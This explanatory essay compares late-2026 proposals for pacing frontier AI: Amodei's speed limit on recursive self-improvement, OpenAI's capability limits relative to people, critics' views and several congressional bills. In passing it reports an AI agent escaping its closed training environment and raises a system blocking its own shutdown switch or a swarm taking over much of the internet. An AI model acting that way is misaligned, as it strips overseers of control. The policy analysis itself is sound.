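On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a leading model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test and audit the models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside every leading company.
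4. A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. Governments would pace the frontier itself, by blocking models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

He also wants the government to be able to stop companies from releasing a dangerous model or using it internally. Internal use matters because a model can help build its successor without being released. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further.

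This is tougher than what Anthropic had been asking for in private. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that it was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and arguably made dangerous releases harder to prevent.

Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. He objects to treating the danger as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how carefully people build the technology. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

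The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this last point instead of arguing for it. He is right that Amodei's case depends mostly on it. The fact that careless developers can make AI more dangerous doesn't show that careful ones can make a superintelligence safe. METR's October review also gives the claim little support, since METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities.

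### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei's speed limit would require a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future models. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure and reports that Anthropic may add days over time.

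A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers keep working with the older model. If the new model would make research twice as fast, 14 days of work with the old model equals seven with the new one, so the company loses only seven days. If the new model were only 10% faster, the company would lose little more than one day. The rule therefore slows progress most when each model is much better than the last, which is also when runaway progress is most likely. A company could weaken the rule by releasing many small upgrades that each fall short of "significantly greater".

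In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects. He works at the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario. The table gives his median estimates, which he calls highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, for every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
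| 14 days' wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. The Straits Times reported that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems.

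Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Both can be right, because Anthropic loses part of its lead during the delay, but its researchers keep working, so the postponed run can start with better methods.

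### OpenAI's limit relative to people

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say it is imperative to continue building smarter AI, and that keeping people in control is also a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want leading developers to share the principles that these limits should loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a developer should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

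Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason for the limit, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. On this view, solving alignment would not complete the transition, because people might still be unable to follow or overrule decisions made on their behalf. Letting the limit rise with human ability also gives Vinge's intelligence amplification a new purpose, since improving people's abilities would help determine how far AI may advance.

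OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten each time has a perplexity of 10. At one in five, its perplexity is 5, so lower scores are better. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ". A shared score would be hard to dispute if everyone tested on the same unseen text. But it is an odd way to compare AI with people, since language models became better than people at guessing the next word long before they matched people at most other work. A model can also become more dangerous through better tools or training on long tasks without predicting ordinary text any better.

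Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The essay is less definite here than the company's 2023 proposal, which at least described an inspecting authority. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the educational technologist Stephen Downes called the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the text as it stands, because a limit that moves can still restrain a company only if somebody else decides when to move it.

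OpenAI says it briefly paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". The same month, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the company said it planned to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, while finding ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". So OpenAI wants AI to take over much of the research that Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow, and relies on people keeping some role in it.

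### Slower, or not at all

Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks they would provide far too little time. He doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to help them. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that they are serious. He would have the companies resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

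He also wants to limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Amodei puts more trust in blocking models whose safety has not kept up. A limit on computing power is cruder, but inspectors could apply it without first determining how dangerous a model is, which METR's review suggests nobody can yet do reliably.

How long a slowdown someone should accept depends heavily on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. At present death rates, about 7.5% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. Someone who counts only existing people and puts the risk at 5% should refuse the delay, because even removing the whole risk would not make up for those deaths. If they agree with Irving that the risk is about 50%, they should accept the delay if it would lower the risk by at least about four percentage points. Someone who also counts future generations can accept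 ten years in both cases.

Häggström thinks Amodei should stop. He had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to a system nobody can stop, the 14-day waits add 84 days to everyone's lives. This is generous to Anthropic, because it assumes no progress happens during the waits.

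He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. This puts him on one side of a debate about whether companies should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes the idea, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have replied to Alexander.

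If the leading companies are only a few months apart, one that stopped alone would delay superintelligence by a few months at most, unless others followed. It would also lose its influence over how the others build superintelligence. But a company that announced it was giving up an enormous business because the work was too dangerous might persuade governments more effectively than any essay could. The case for stopping alone therefore depends mostly on the "raise awareness" half of the slogan, which nobody has tested.

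Others think a slowdown is dangerous or unnecessary. Those who think it dangerous usually say that a rival country would get ahead, which Amodei accepts as a reason against stopping but not against slowing down. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wants safeguards that still let America move fast, according to Hashim and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor's view suggests that a speed limit in the laboratory is unnecessary if people adopt AI gradually, because gradual adoption already solves the problem the limit is meant to solve. But Narayanan makes an exception for RSI, which the waiting period is designed to slow.

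### Who benefits from the warning

The political scientist Dave Karpf believes Amodei means what he writes but thinks he should not have the power to act on it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's stock market listing, which took place in November. He argues that every part of the September plan would help Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of everyone.

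Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the government forces them to and can impose severe fines. He says an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. He expects the result to look like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

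Amodei answers part of this in his November essay by calling for a law that would make the evaluators compulsory. METR has also criticised Anthropic in public, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic kept the right to veto or redact METR's October review, and banks have no such right over their supervisors' reviews. The waiting period doesn't fit well with Karpf's claim that the plans favour Anthropic, because the company's pledge covers only models that advance the frontier, so if every company made the same pledge, the leader would wait most often.

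A broader objection is that promises of paradise and warnings of doom both make the companies seem more important than they are. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the race to build AGI already harms marginalised people and concentrates power, while companies avoid accountability by talking about safety and benefit to humanity. They also argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and said they would prefer developers to build tools with a defined purpose.

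This objection is about motives and attention, and it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Good and Vinge described the danger decades before these companies existed, and a warning can be true even if companies profit from it. The objection does give people a reason not to let the companies write the rules, and to ask what a proposed law would do for those whom AI is harming now. People who worry about extinction can also accept the recommendation to build limited tools. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone and people who consider it a marketing slogan can both support the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

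### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have drafted laws that would take some of these decisions away from the companies. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu announced the first and simplest of these in July 2026, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. This would make Davis's off switch a legal requirement, but the switch works only if the system doesn't prevent anyone from using it.

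Three broader bills followed, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest to be the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would meet much of Karpf's objection by putting government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release. The bill is also the first to deal directly with pacing. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep meaningful human oversight of their research, which would in effect let it ban full RSI.

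Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that AI offered great opportunity and posed an existential threat, and that placing independent monitors inside AI companies was among the most promising ideas. Approval before release would do less to slow RSI than the SAFE AI Act's limits, since a company can use an unreleased model for its own research. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

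The table compares the bills with the other proposals, including the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

| Proposal | Length of delay | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No fixed length | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No fixed length | Countries, by force if necessary | Knowing how to build superintelligence safely |
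| Häggström | Stop now | Each company, whatever the others do | Not specified |
| AI Futures Project | Many years | The United States and China, by agreement | High confidence in safety, or China's refusal to slow down |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days for each major new model | A US agency | The period runs out, unless the agency extends it |
| Anthropic's pledge | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | The period runs out |
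| Anthropic's postponed training run | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Not specified | Not specified | Proof of sufficient safeguards at each threshold |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Depends on the limits CAISI sets | The Commerce Department | CAISI relaxes the limits, or a blocked model meets the standards |
| MONITOR Act | Until the government approves a model | The Commerce Department | Approval |

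Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have begun until the middle of 2028. Amodei warned that a swarm could take over much of the internet sometime between March and September 2027. He had complained about this mismatch in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

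Two measures could come sooner. The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous work almost immediately, and a White House task force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.
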